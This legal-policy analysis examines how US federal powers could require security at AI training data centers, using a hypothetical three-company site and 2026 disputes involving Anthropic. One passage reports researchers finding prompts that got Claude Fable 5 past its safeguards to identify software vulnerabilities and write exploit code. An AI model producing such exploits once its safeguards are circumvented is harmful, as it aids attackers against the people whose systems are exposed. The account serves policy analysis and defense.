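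Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished in *Lawfare* that week between two demands the Pentagon might make. It might want the existing model without the contract's restrictions on its use, or it might want Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain requests. He thought the government had a stronger case for the first, because it could say it was ordering something Anthropic already made and disputing only the terms. The second would be an order for a product that did not exist and that Anthropic objected to making.

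The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of invoking the act, and no later use of the act against the company is publicly known. The threat therefore set no legal precedent, but it showed that an administration was willing to consider the act for something well outside ordinary procurement.

At the example site, an order that B keep a military cluster on a separate network is close to Rozenshtein's first case if B already offers separate networks. An order that C rebuild its training system so that no employee could copy the weights is closer to the second. The Pentagon would be buying something in both cases. The Anthropic dispute does not support an order without a purchase, because the Pentagon was a customer trying to obtain a product.

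### Paying for security

Title III of the act lets the government strengthen industry with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The loan guarantee section names "critical infrastructure" providers and allows support to "protect" services essential to the national defense. A guaranteed loan for an AI compute facility's perimeter security and backup power would fit that language, and the government could require a given level of security in return. Another section allows federal agencies to install government-owned equipment in private industrial facilities. Such equipment might include sensors or hardware that protects encryption keys.

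Before using the Defense Production Act for purchases or subsidies, the President must normally determine that the item is essential to defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the law is the most practical way to get it. Such aid above $50 million for one shortfall requires an act of Congress, although this requirement can be waived in an emergency.

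Title III also depends on the owner's cooperation. Company A can decline the loan and avoid the conditions, and a company that can finance a 500-megawatt campus may not need federal money to secure it. Title III could work better for a smaller operator, or for an expensive protection that has no commercial benefit.

President Trump invoked the act in June 2026, during the war with Iran, to relieve bottlenecks in munitions production, but even then the administration used voluntary agreements among companies, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could use such an agreement to coordinate their defenses, but none would have to join.

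### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 705 lets the President obtain information, by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, as needed to administer or enforce the act. It also allows inspections of premises. Its information-gathering power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and Commerce has long used it to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors.

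President Biden applied section 705 to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days from two groups. Companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models had to report:

- their training plans, and the physical and computer security protecting the training process against sophisticated threats
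- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and computer security protecting them
- the results of safety tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order set interim technical thresholds, and in September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation with its own:

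| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Cluster | Machines in one data center with links above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second | Links above 300 gigabits per second and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second |
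| Timing | On an ongoing basis | Every quarter, covering activity planned for the next six months |

An operation is a single arithmetic step. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the capacity threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ of them. That capacity equals roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip when Biden signed the order. A 500-megawatt campus could power a few times as many, so the example site would have been well above the threshold.

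In late January 2024, the White House said Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require leading AI developers to report to it. The proposed rule would have made this reporting routine by requiring companies to notify Commerce each quarter and then answer its questions about their security and testing within 30 days. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies at first.

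President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule. The revocation ended the program but did not change section 705, so a President could order similar reports again without action by Congress while the act is in force. If the act expires on December 11, it is less clear whether that power would continue. Section 705 extends the power for two years after the act expires, but the expiry clause does not list section 705 among the sections that survive.

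The reporting duty probably had a sounder legal basis than compulsory security orders would. Congress expressly allowed studies of industry's capacity to support national defense, and asking whether that industry can keep its most important products out of foreign hands is a reasonable part of such a study. Critics could still object that section 705 exists to help administer the act and that the reports were not connected to any rated order or loan.

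### Asking about security and requiring it

The 2023 order required companies to describe their protections but set no minimum for them. If developer C had reported that it stored its weights without encryption and that 2,000 employees could copy them, it would have complied in full. The government could have objected, but it could not have used section 705 to order C to encrypt the files or reduce the number of people with access. The act's penalties apply to a company that refuses to answer a lawful demand, but not to one that answers and reports poor security.

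The way the order divided its questions would also have left a gap at the example site. C had to describe security because it developed the model. B, as the likely holder of the cluster, had to report only its existence, location and size. A did not develop a model and probably did not possess the computers, so it might have reported nothing, even though it controlled the fences and guards. C would have had to describe A's protections using whatever its landlord or cloud provider had told it. A future order could fix this by requiring all three companies to answer the security questions.

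Reporting can still improve security. A company that has to put its protections in writing may notice weaknesses, and an executive may be reluctant to sign a report that admits to obvious ones. Publicity would add little pressure, because section 705 generally bars publication of confidential business information. The government could use the answers to write the security terms of a rated order or to show Congress why a new law is necessary. Until such an order or law takes effect, C could read the government's concerns about its encryption and change nothing.

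## Attaching security conditions through export controls and emergency economic powers

Export controls and emergency economic powers can bind a private company even if it sells nothing to the government, but both require the involvement of a foreign person, buyer, owner or supplier. At the example site, the foreign engineers are the most likely basis for using these powers. The Department of Commerce would first have to impose export controls on the model weights or other technology they work with.

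### What export law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a deemed export. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A sale between two American companies in Texas is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

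The act does not treat citizens, lawful permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons. The rule therefore covers engineers on temporary work visas but not those with green cards.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system, and it can require a license in several ways:

- **A list.** The Commerce Control List names more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations, according to the Institute for Law & AI.
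- **A rule about use.** A company may need a license even for an unlisted item if it knows or has reason to suspect that the item will help to make, say, missiles or chemical weapons.
- **A letter to one company.** An "is informed" letter tells a company privately that it now needs a license for certain transactions.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and that broader public rules often follow. In August 2022, for example, letters stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their leading AI chips to China, and Commerce published general restrictions that October.

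The act also lets Commerce attach conditions to a license, so Commerce could allow a company to share a technology only if the company secures it in specified ways. The rules generally do not cover software or information that a company has published without restrictions, so they would not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

### How foreign engineers bring the site within reach

Suppose developer C employs an Indian engineer on a temporary visa who opens checkpoints to find out why a training run has stalled. Commerce does not currently enforce any general control on model weights, so C needs no license to give her access. Commerce could change that as follows:

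1. It adds the weights to the control list, or sends C a letter, and applies the requirement to deemed exports. A listing does not always cover these, because Commerce can exempt them.
2. C applies for a license before the engineer sees the weights again.
3. Commerce grants the license on condition that C encrypts the weights, logs every access and limits who can copy them.
4. If C ignores a condition, it violates the license.

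The Commerce Department already asks companies seeking deemed export licenses for security measures. Its guidance describes a technology control plan that covers physical security, computer security, staff screening, training and self-checks. Such a plan normally keeps a foreign employee away from technology that the license does not cover. Commerce could ask for more, but its legal position would be weaker for conditions less closely tied to the controlled technology. A requirement to encrypt model weights would be easier to defend than one to install a vehicle barrier at the front gate, because encryption directly affects what the employee can take away.

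C could also avoid the conditions by moving its foreign engineers to other work. This might be very costly for an AI developer, but C would then have no license and would owe Commerce no security plan. Export law would have reduced the number of foreign engineers on the work, but the site would be no more secure against anyone else.

The other two companies would be harder to reach. Company A has no access to the weights, so it has nothing to release. Company B's foreign technicians repair servers full of export-controlled chips, but a chip is a commodity, not technology or source code, so handling one is not by itself a deemed export. A technician who could in theory copy C's files may not trigger the rule either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because no technology has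 been revealed.

A spy who steals C's weights and sends them abroad has made an unlawful export, but C has not necessarily made one by failing to stop the spy. Without a license condition or another specific duty, export law contains few direct requirements for how C must keep thieves out. It does offer one incentive for security, because since 2016 sending or storing technology has not counted as an export if the company encrypts it end to end to a stated standard and keeps it out of certain countries.

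### The 2025 diffusion rule

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule restricted where companies could send advanced AI chips and, for the first time, added model weights to the control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 reporting order. Companies needed a license to export those weights to any country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies.

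The rule also set security conditions for data centers abroad. A cloud company that wanted to ship large numbers of chips without a separate license each time could apply for approved status. In return, it had to meet requirements for computer security, physical security, staff and suppliers. The benchmark for computer security was FedRAMP High, the government's strictest set of controls for civilian agencies' cloud services. An approved American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

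These conditions were close to a security standard for training facilities, but they would not have applied to the example site. Company B does not need an export license to install chips on an American campus, so it would have had no reason to accept the conditions there.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) describes entry 4E091 as currently unenforced. In either case, C has no enforced license requirement to satisfy.

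Commerce could quickly bring back an export control on model weights without going to Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of its decisions from the usual public comment requirement. But no court ruled on the 2025 rule, so the control's legality remains untested.

### Security conditions on chip exports

Commerce now negotiates security terms mostly through individual licenses. In November 2025 it allowed two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A January 2026 rule allows it to review sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case. The buyer must show that it has sufficient security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave the country.

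These conditions all protect American chips in foreign hands. Within the United States, the main obligation is to know who is using the chips. WilmerHale advises data center companies to check their tenants and cloud customers against BIS's list of warning signs. A customer's written assurance may not be enough if the circumstances look suspicious, according to PYMNTS's summary of a report by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Company B would therefore need to look closely at a foreign customer that wanted to train a model on its chips. C is an American company training its own models, so this duty does not require any additional fencing or encryption at the example site.

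### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for cyber defense.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for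 everyone.

Lutnick's letter did not explain what had prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that older and weaker models could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

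The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account has a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised the issue.

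Anthropic did not sue. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes how it worked with the government instead, and also changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship. The restrictions ended in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license, and Anthropic shuts off both models. |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at Commerce. |
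| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. It also exempts Anthropic's own foreign employees for that model. |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the license requirement for both models. |
| July 1 | Anthropic begins restoring public access to Fable 5. |

To get the export controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter. The company says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes three promises by the company recorded in Lutnick's final letter: to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

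Anthropic separately announced that it would give the government early access to important new models and set aside computing power for official testing. It also promised to work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

### Whether the June order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, provides for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a BIS rule (15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)), applies when an item may reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

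Neither provision easily supports Commerce's order. The military intelligence rule applies to named countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including a Canadian programmer in Toronto. If officials believed that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, that concern would fit the rule better, but it would not explain a worldwide ban.

The other provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process. Kessler maintained that "is informed" letters do not need the interagency review that license applications go through. That may be adequate for the military intelligence rule, but it does not show that anyone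 had identified these models as an emerging technology.

The deeper problem is whether using a model remotely is an export at all. Fable 5 users typed questions and received answers, but never saw the weights or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

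Commerce could reply that a rival can learn a lot from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because the regulations do not treat giving someone a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

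Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analyzed the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He has also suggested that a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. Lutnick's letter did not rely on that theory, since it restricted the models rather than particular answers.

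No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a California software company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

A control on weights would be easier to defend than the June order. An engineer who opens a file of weights receives the weights themselves, and both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review accept that this is probably a release of technology. Commerce would still need to show that weights meet the legal definition of technology, which is information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Even so, requiring C to protect its weights before foreign staff may use them would avoid the hardest question in the Anthropic dispute.

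### How much leverage the episode revealed

Commerce obtained promises about future behavior from an American company within 18 days, without a hearing, a published rule or a court order. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request the same month, although it had received no known order.

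Anthropic remained under pressure after the settlement because Lutnick's June 30 letter reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Now that Anthropic may collect citizenship data, it could perhaps obey a second order by excluding only foreign users. That would hurt the company less, which might make Commerce more willing to issue such an order.

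None of the published commitments requires better protection of buildings or stored weights. A promise to address "security risks associated with the models" might cover theft, but the detailed terms are not public. Commerce could have asked for more. If it threatened to restrict C's next model unless C encrypted its weights and screened its staff, C would probably agree, because losing most of its customers for even a few weeks would cost far more than the security measures.

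Such a bargain would not amount to a security standard, because its terms would differ from company to company. Commerce would have the most leverage over a developer with a popular product on sale, and much less over A and B, which have no model to lose. C might also fight a demand unrelated to foreign access, and a court would then have to examine a legal theory that Anthropic chose not to challenge.

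### What IEEPA requires

The President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) even when nothing is exported. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He may then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it.

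Declaring an emergency would be easy, since foreign intelligence services that steal AI models are a foreign threat. Showing a foreign interest at the example site would be harder. The government has long interpreted "interest" to include indirect and partial interests, so a foreign customer's data on B's servers or a foreign supplier's maintenance contract could count. A server that B bought outright from a Taiwanese manufacturer probably would not, because the manufacturer keeps no stake in it.

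Even where a foreign interest exists, an order has to address that interest. A Japanese customer's database on one of B's servers might justify a rule about how B handles the database, but it would be a poor basis for an order about fences around the whole campus or about weights that belong entirely to C. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling is another reason for the government to be careful about reading the act broadly.

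IEEPA also bars the President from controlling "informational materials", a category that includes publications, films and artworks. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. Secret weights are less like a publication, but a developer would probably try the argument.

### The data security program

The Justice Department's data security program, which took effect in April 2025, is the best working example of mandatory security requirements under IEEPA. It is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, and certain government-related data, away from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

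The program bans some transactions, such as selling the data to a buyer in one of those countries. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements that give a "covered person" access to the data only if the American company meets security requirements written by CISA. Covered persons include companies based in the six countries, companies at least half owned by them, and individuals who live there.

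CISA's requirements are detailed enough for an auditor to check. A company must:

- keep an inventory of the relevant systems and name someone responsible for their security
- fix weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit, within a set time
- require more than a password at login, or else very strong passwords
- keep logs of access
- use encryption, masking or similar methods so that the covered person cannot read the protected data

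An independent auditor must examine the company's compliance every year. The requirements are binding because the Justice Department prohibits the transaction without them, but a company can avoid them by declining the transaction.

Suppose B stores health records on 50,000 Americans for a hospital group and wants to hire a maintenance firm in Shanghai. That is above the program's 10,000-person threshold for health data, so B may hire the firm only if B meets CISA's requirements. If B hires a firm in Ohio instead, the program does not apply.

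The foreign engineers at the example site do not bring it under the program. The Justice Department counts anyone physically in the United States as a U.S. person unless it has specifically designated that individual, so even a Chinese citizen working on the campus would ordinarily fall outside the rule. Export law would treat the same engineer as a foreign person. Model weights are not one of the program's data categories, although C's training data could include data that falls within them.

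The program's design could still serve as a model. A President could declare an emergency over the theft of AI models and let vendors, employees and investors from certain countries access weights only at sites that meet a security standard. This rule would stay close to IEEPA's text, because each restricted transaction would involve a foreign party. It would not apply to a facility with no such transactions, however poor its security.

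### Supply-chain rules and unfinished proposals

In 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit American communications and computing technology. The Commerce Department uses that order to review transactions involving technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. It can block a transaction or impose protective measures. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

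This power could affect American owners directly, because it depends on whether the products they buy have a foreign connection. If B's server management software came from a Chinese company, Commerce could order B to stop using it or disconnect it from the internet. Commerce could not use the same power to make B fix an equally dangerous flaw in American software.

Officials had shown interest in rules specifically for data centers but had finalized none by June 2026, according to PYMNTS. The administration did not seem eager to use the power more widely. At the July hearing, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga asked why BIS had not acted on a request that four committee chairmen had made nine months earlier to use the power in several high-risk sectors.

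Commerce also has not finalized a rule it proposed in January 2024, which would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The government would learn more about who rents American computing power, but the rule would not require B to protect C's weights. B would also have nothing to report about C, because C is American.

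### Executive Order 14421

President Trump declared another emergency on August 26, 2026, over foreign-produced equipment in the high-voltage power system. Executive Order 14421 lets the Department of Energy act against equipment linked to a "Covered Foreign Entity" if it finds a national security risk. The department may block a purchase or installation, or allow it on security conditions. It may also require owners to monitor or isolate equipment, and may set conditions for running equipment already installed (National Law Review, 2026).

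The equipment includes large transformers, batteries, circuit breakers, backup generators and industrial control systems, along with their software and remote access. It also includes the backup power supplies that support critical infrastructure. Many of these items are standard at a large data center. The order leaves out facilities used only for local distribution of electricity, so the department will have to decide where the power system ends and a customer's own equipment begins.

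The department asked for public comments by October 9 but had not decided which equipment the program would cover. Once it decides, company A could, for example, face an order to disconnect the remote maintenance link on a Chinese-made transformer. That would improve security at the example site by closing one route for the kind of attack that disturbs the grid.

The power over existing equipment looks the most open to challenge. IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a foreign manufacturer that has sold a transformer and been paid in full may no longer have one. The government would have a better case if the manufacturer still had a service contract or controlled the transformer's software.

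### What these powers could require at the example site

The last column of the table covers the foreign investor variant.

| Instrument | Example site | With a foreign investor in A |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | If Commerce controls the weights, it can require C to protect them before foreign engineers see them. A has nothing to release. | No change for C. A license would be necessary before the investor's foreign staff could see controlled technology. |
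| A new order under IEEPA | Conditions on particular foreign contracts or foreign-held property at the site. | Possibly conditions on dealings in A's land and buildings as well. |
| Data security program | Nothing, unless a covered person gains access to protected data. | CISA's requirements, if the investor is a covered person and the deal gives it access to protected data. |
| Technology supply-chain rules | Removal or isolation of risky technology from a foreign adversary. | The same, and perhaps a review of A's services if an adversary's company controls A. |
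| Executive Order 14421 | Conditions on certain foreign power equipment, once the Department of Energy has set up the program. | The same, because the order depends on the equipment and its suppliers. |

Which rules apply depends heavily on the investor's nationality. A Canadian pension fund would supply the foreign interest that IEEPA requires but would not be a covered person under the data security program, unless a company from one of the six countries owned half of it. A Chinese investor could trigger both the data security program and the supply-chain rules. The Justice Department's examples include a fund in a country of concern that takes a majority stake in an American data center storing health data. If the example site held only C's weights and no protected data, the same investment would not trigger CISA's requirements.

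A foreign stake in A might also give the President some authority over B and C, since both use A's building and an IEEPA order could in principle set conditions on that use. A would argue that a shareholder owns shares in the company, not the company's land. That argument would be strong if the foreign stake were small, but weaker if the investor held most of the shares, because sanctions rules under IEEPA already treat a company as blocked once blocked owners hold half of it.

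Even then, the government would need to connect the security terms to the foreign threat that justified the emergency. Keeping the investor's staff out of the server halls would be easy to justify. An order that C encrypt its weights against all intruders would be harder to justify, because C's weights would be just as exposed to most thieves if A's shareholders were all American. Reviewing the investment itself would be a more direct way to obtain terms from A, since the investor needs the deal to go through.

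## Getting the owner's agreement through contracts, land and investment reviews

A federal agency can often get a company to agree to security standards that the agency has no power to impose. If the company wants a government contract, a lease of federal land or approval for a foreign investor, the agency can make security a condition of its consent. The company can usually avoid the condition by giving up the benefit. This method works mainly in the three variants of the example site.

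### Limits on what the government may ask in return

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, may choose its suppliers and set the terms of its purchases. But an agency has only the authority to buy that Congress gave it.

In September 2021 President Biden told agencies to require that many federal contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a 1949 act that lets the President set policies for economical and efficient procurement. Appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits stopped the government from enforcing the requirement against the parties before them, largely because they read the act as covering how the government buys things, not contractors' health rules. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but vacated its ruling after the mandate ended. Requiring a supplier to protect a model that the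 Pentagon is buying is much closer to ordinary procurement than a vaccine mandate is, but requiring it to protect everything else it owns would be harder to defend.

The Constitution also limits conditions on benefits. In a 2013 case about groups fighting HIV abroad, the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. Under *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), when an agency demands property in return for a land-use permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. An ordinary security term, such as a fence or encrypted storage, would not raise a problem under either rule. *Dolan* might apply if an agency demanded part of a company's campus in exchange for a permit.

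### Security terms in defense and cloud contracts

The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause applies when a contractor holds certain sensitive but unclassified defense information. The contractor must meet 110 NIST requirements for protecting the computers that store or handle the information, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and pass the same duties to subcontractors that receive it. In November 2025 the Pentagon began adding a certification requirement to new contracts. Some contractors may assess themselves, while others need an assessment by an outside firm or the government. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt.

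These duties depend on where the information is kept. If developer C keeps the Pentagon's documents on a separate network, only that network and the systems that protect it have to meet the requirements.

Cloud rules work similarly. Before a civilian agency puts its data on company B's cloud, B normally needs an authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. The authorization covers a defined set of systems, and large cloud companies often build separate regions for government customers. B could therefore run a very secure government region in one state and apply none of that region's controls at the example site.

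In the Pentagon contract variant, whether the clause applies to the training site depends on what the Pentagon buys. If it gives C military data and pays for a model trained on that data, the training cluster handles defense information and the clause applies to it. If it buys access to a model that C had already trained for the public, the weights probably do not count as defense information, and the clause may not apply to the site.

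Anthropic's approvals show how demanding the process can be. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government also authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. But neither approval amounts to an inspection of every site where a developer trains its models, because a facility clearance concerns a company's fitness to hold classified material and a cloud authorization concerns the service that agencies use.

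Congress has asked for something closer to that. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and computer security requirements for AI systems it acquires, and to build them into its procurement rules. A contract clause based on that section could apply to the place where C trains a model as well as the place where soldiers use it. No such clause is known to be in force. (A separate Senate bill would make large Pentagon AI suppliers report incidents.)

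C could decline to bid or let its contract run out. It would then have no continuing duty to secure its commercial models, though it would still have to protect any government information it kept and could be liable for false statements about its past compliance. The contract revenue may not be enough to keep C under contract. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, while its annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

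### The Pentagon's supply-chain case against Anthropic

A developer may care less about losing a government contract than about losing other customers who also work for the government. The Pentagon used that pressure on Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

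The Pentagon made its formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9:

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Risk that the statute describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a covered system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a covered product |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The Pentagon won, 2–1, on September 25 |
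| Effect | The designation and the wider ban on contractors are void | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on defense contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The statute requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and it had not seriously done so. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

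The D.C. Circuit, which had refused in April to suspend the other designation during an active military conflict, reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing Anthropic's petition, reports that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, Anthropic's motive did not matter. The majority also treated the Pentagon's procedural shortcomings as harmless and rejected the retaliation claim.

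On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the decision would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favor (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision is known.

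Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, reasonably argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. But both sides accepted that the Pentagon could replace Claude with another vendor's product, and her order left it free to end its contracts lawfully. She objected to the punishment that the government added to that choice.

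The government would probably fare better in a dispute about weak security than in the dispute about Claude's permitted uses. Suppose C supplies a model to the Pentagon but leaves its training systems so exposed that a foreign service could poison the model. This risk is close to the danger both statutes describe, even on Judge Lin's narrower reading. If the Pentagon documented the risk, considered milder measures and followed the required procedure, it could probably exclude C's model from military systems. The argument is weaker if the only danger is that a thief would copy the weights, since copying does not change the model the Pentagon uses.

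The Pentagon could also bar its contractors from using C's model on defense work, but it could not order them to stop using C's products for everything else, because the government found no law to support such an order against Anthropic. Even then, C could accept the exclusion and leave its site unchanged.

### Security as a condition of federal land

A lease can bind a company for longer than a supply contract because the company cannot move its building. In the federal lease variant, the government could require company A to meet a security standard for as long as the campus stands on federal land, and to include matching terms in its agreements with B and C. If A broke the lease, the government could sue or, if the lease allowed, terminate it.

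President Biden tried this approach in Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025. The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites for large AI data centers and lease them to private developers. Applicants had to plan for the physical and computer security of the facility and for the security of the AI work done there. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, called these requirements a start but not enough to keep strategically important models from foreign adversaries.

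President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before the program had produced a data center. He replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which focuses on faster permits. The new order also opens federal land to data centers, but it lacks a comparable set of security requirements for the companies that build there. An agency can still write such requirements into a lease if the statute authorizing the lease allows them.

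The Energy Department has good authority to set security terms when it leases land for AI data centers. One of its leasing powers, 42 U.S.C. 7256(c), lets the Secretary lease certain unneeded property on terms he considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest. In July 2025 the department chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then invited developers to propose projects. No published lease is known to set a standard for protecting model weights.

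In *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the Center for a New American Security urged the department to prioritize security when choosing sites and to go beyond ordinary commercial standards. The department could do this most easily before a developer signs a lease. Once A has a 30-year lease and a finished building, the department could add a new requirement only if the lease allowed it or A agreed.

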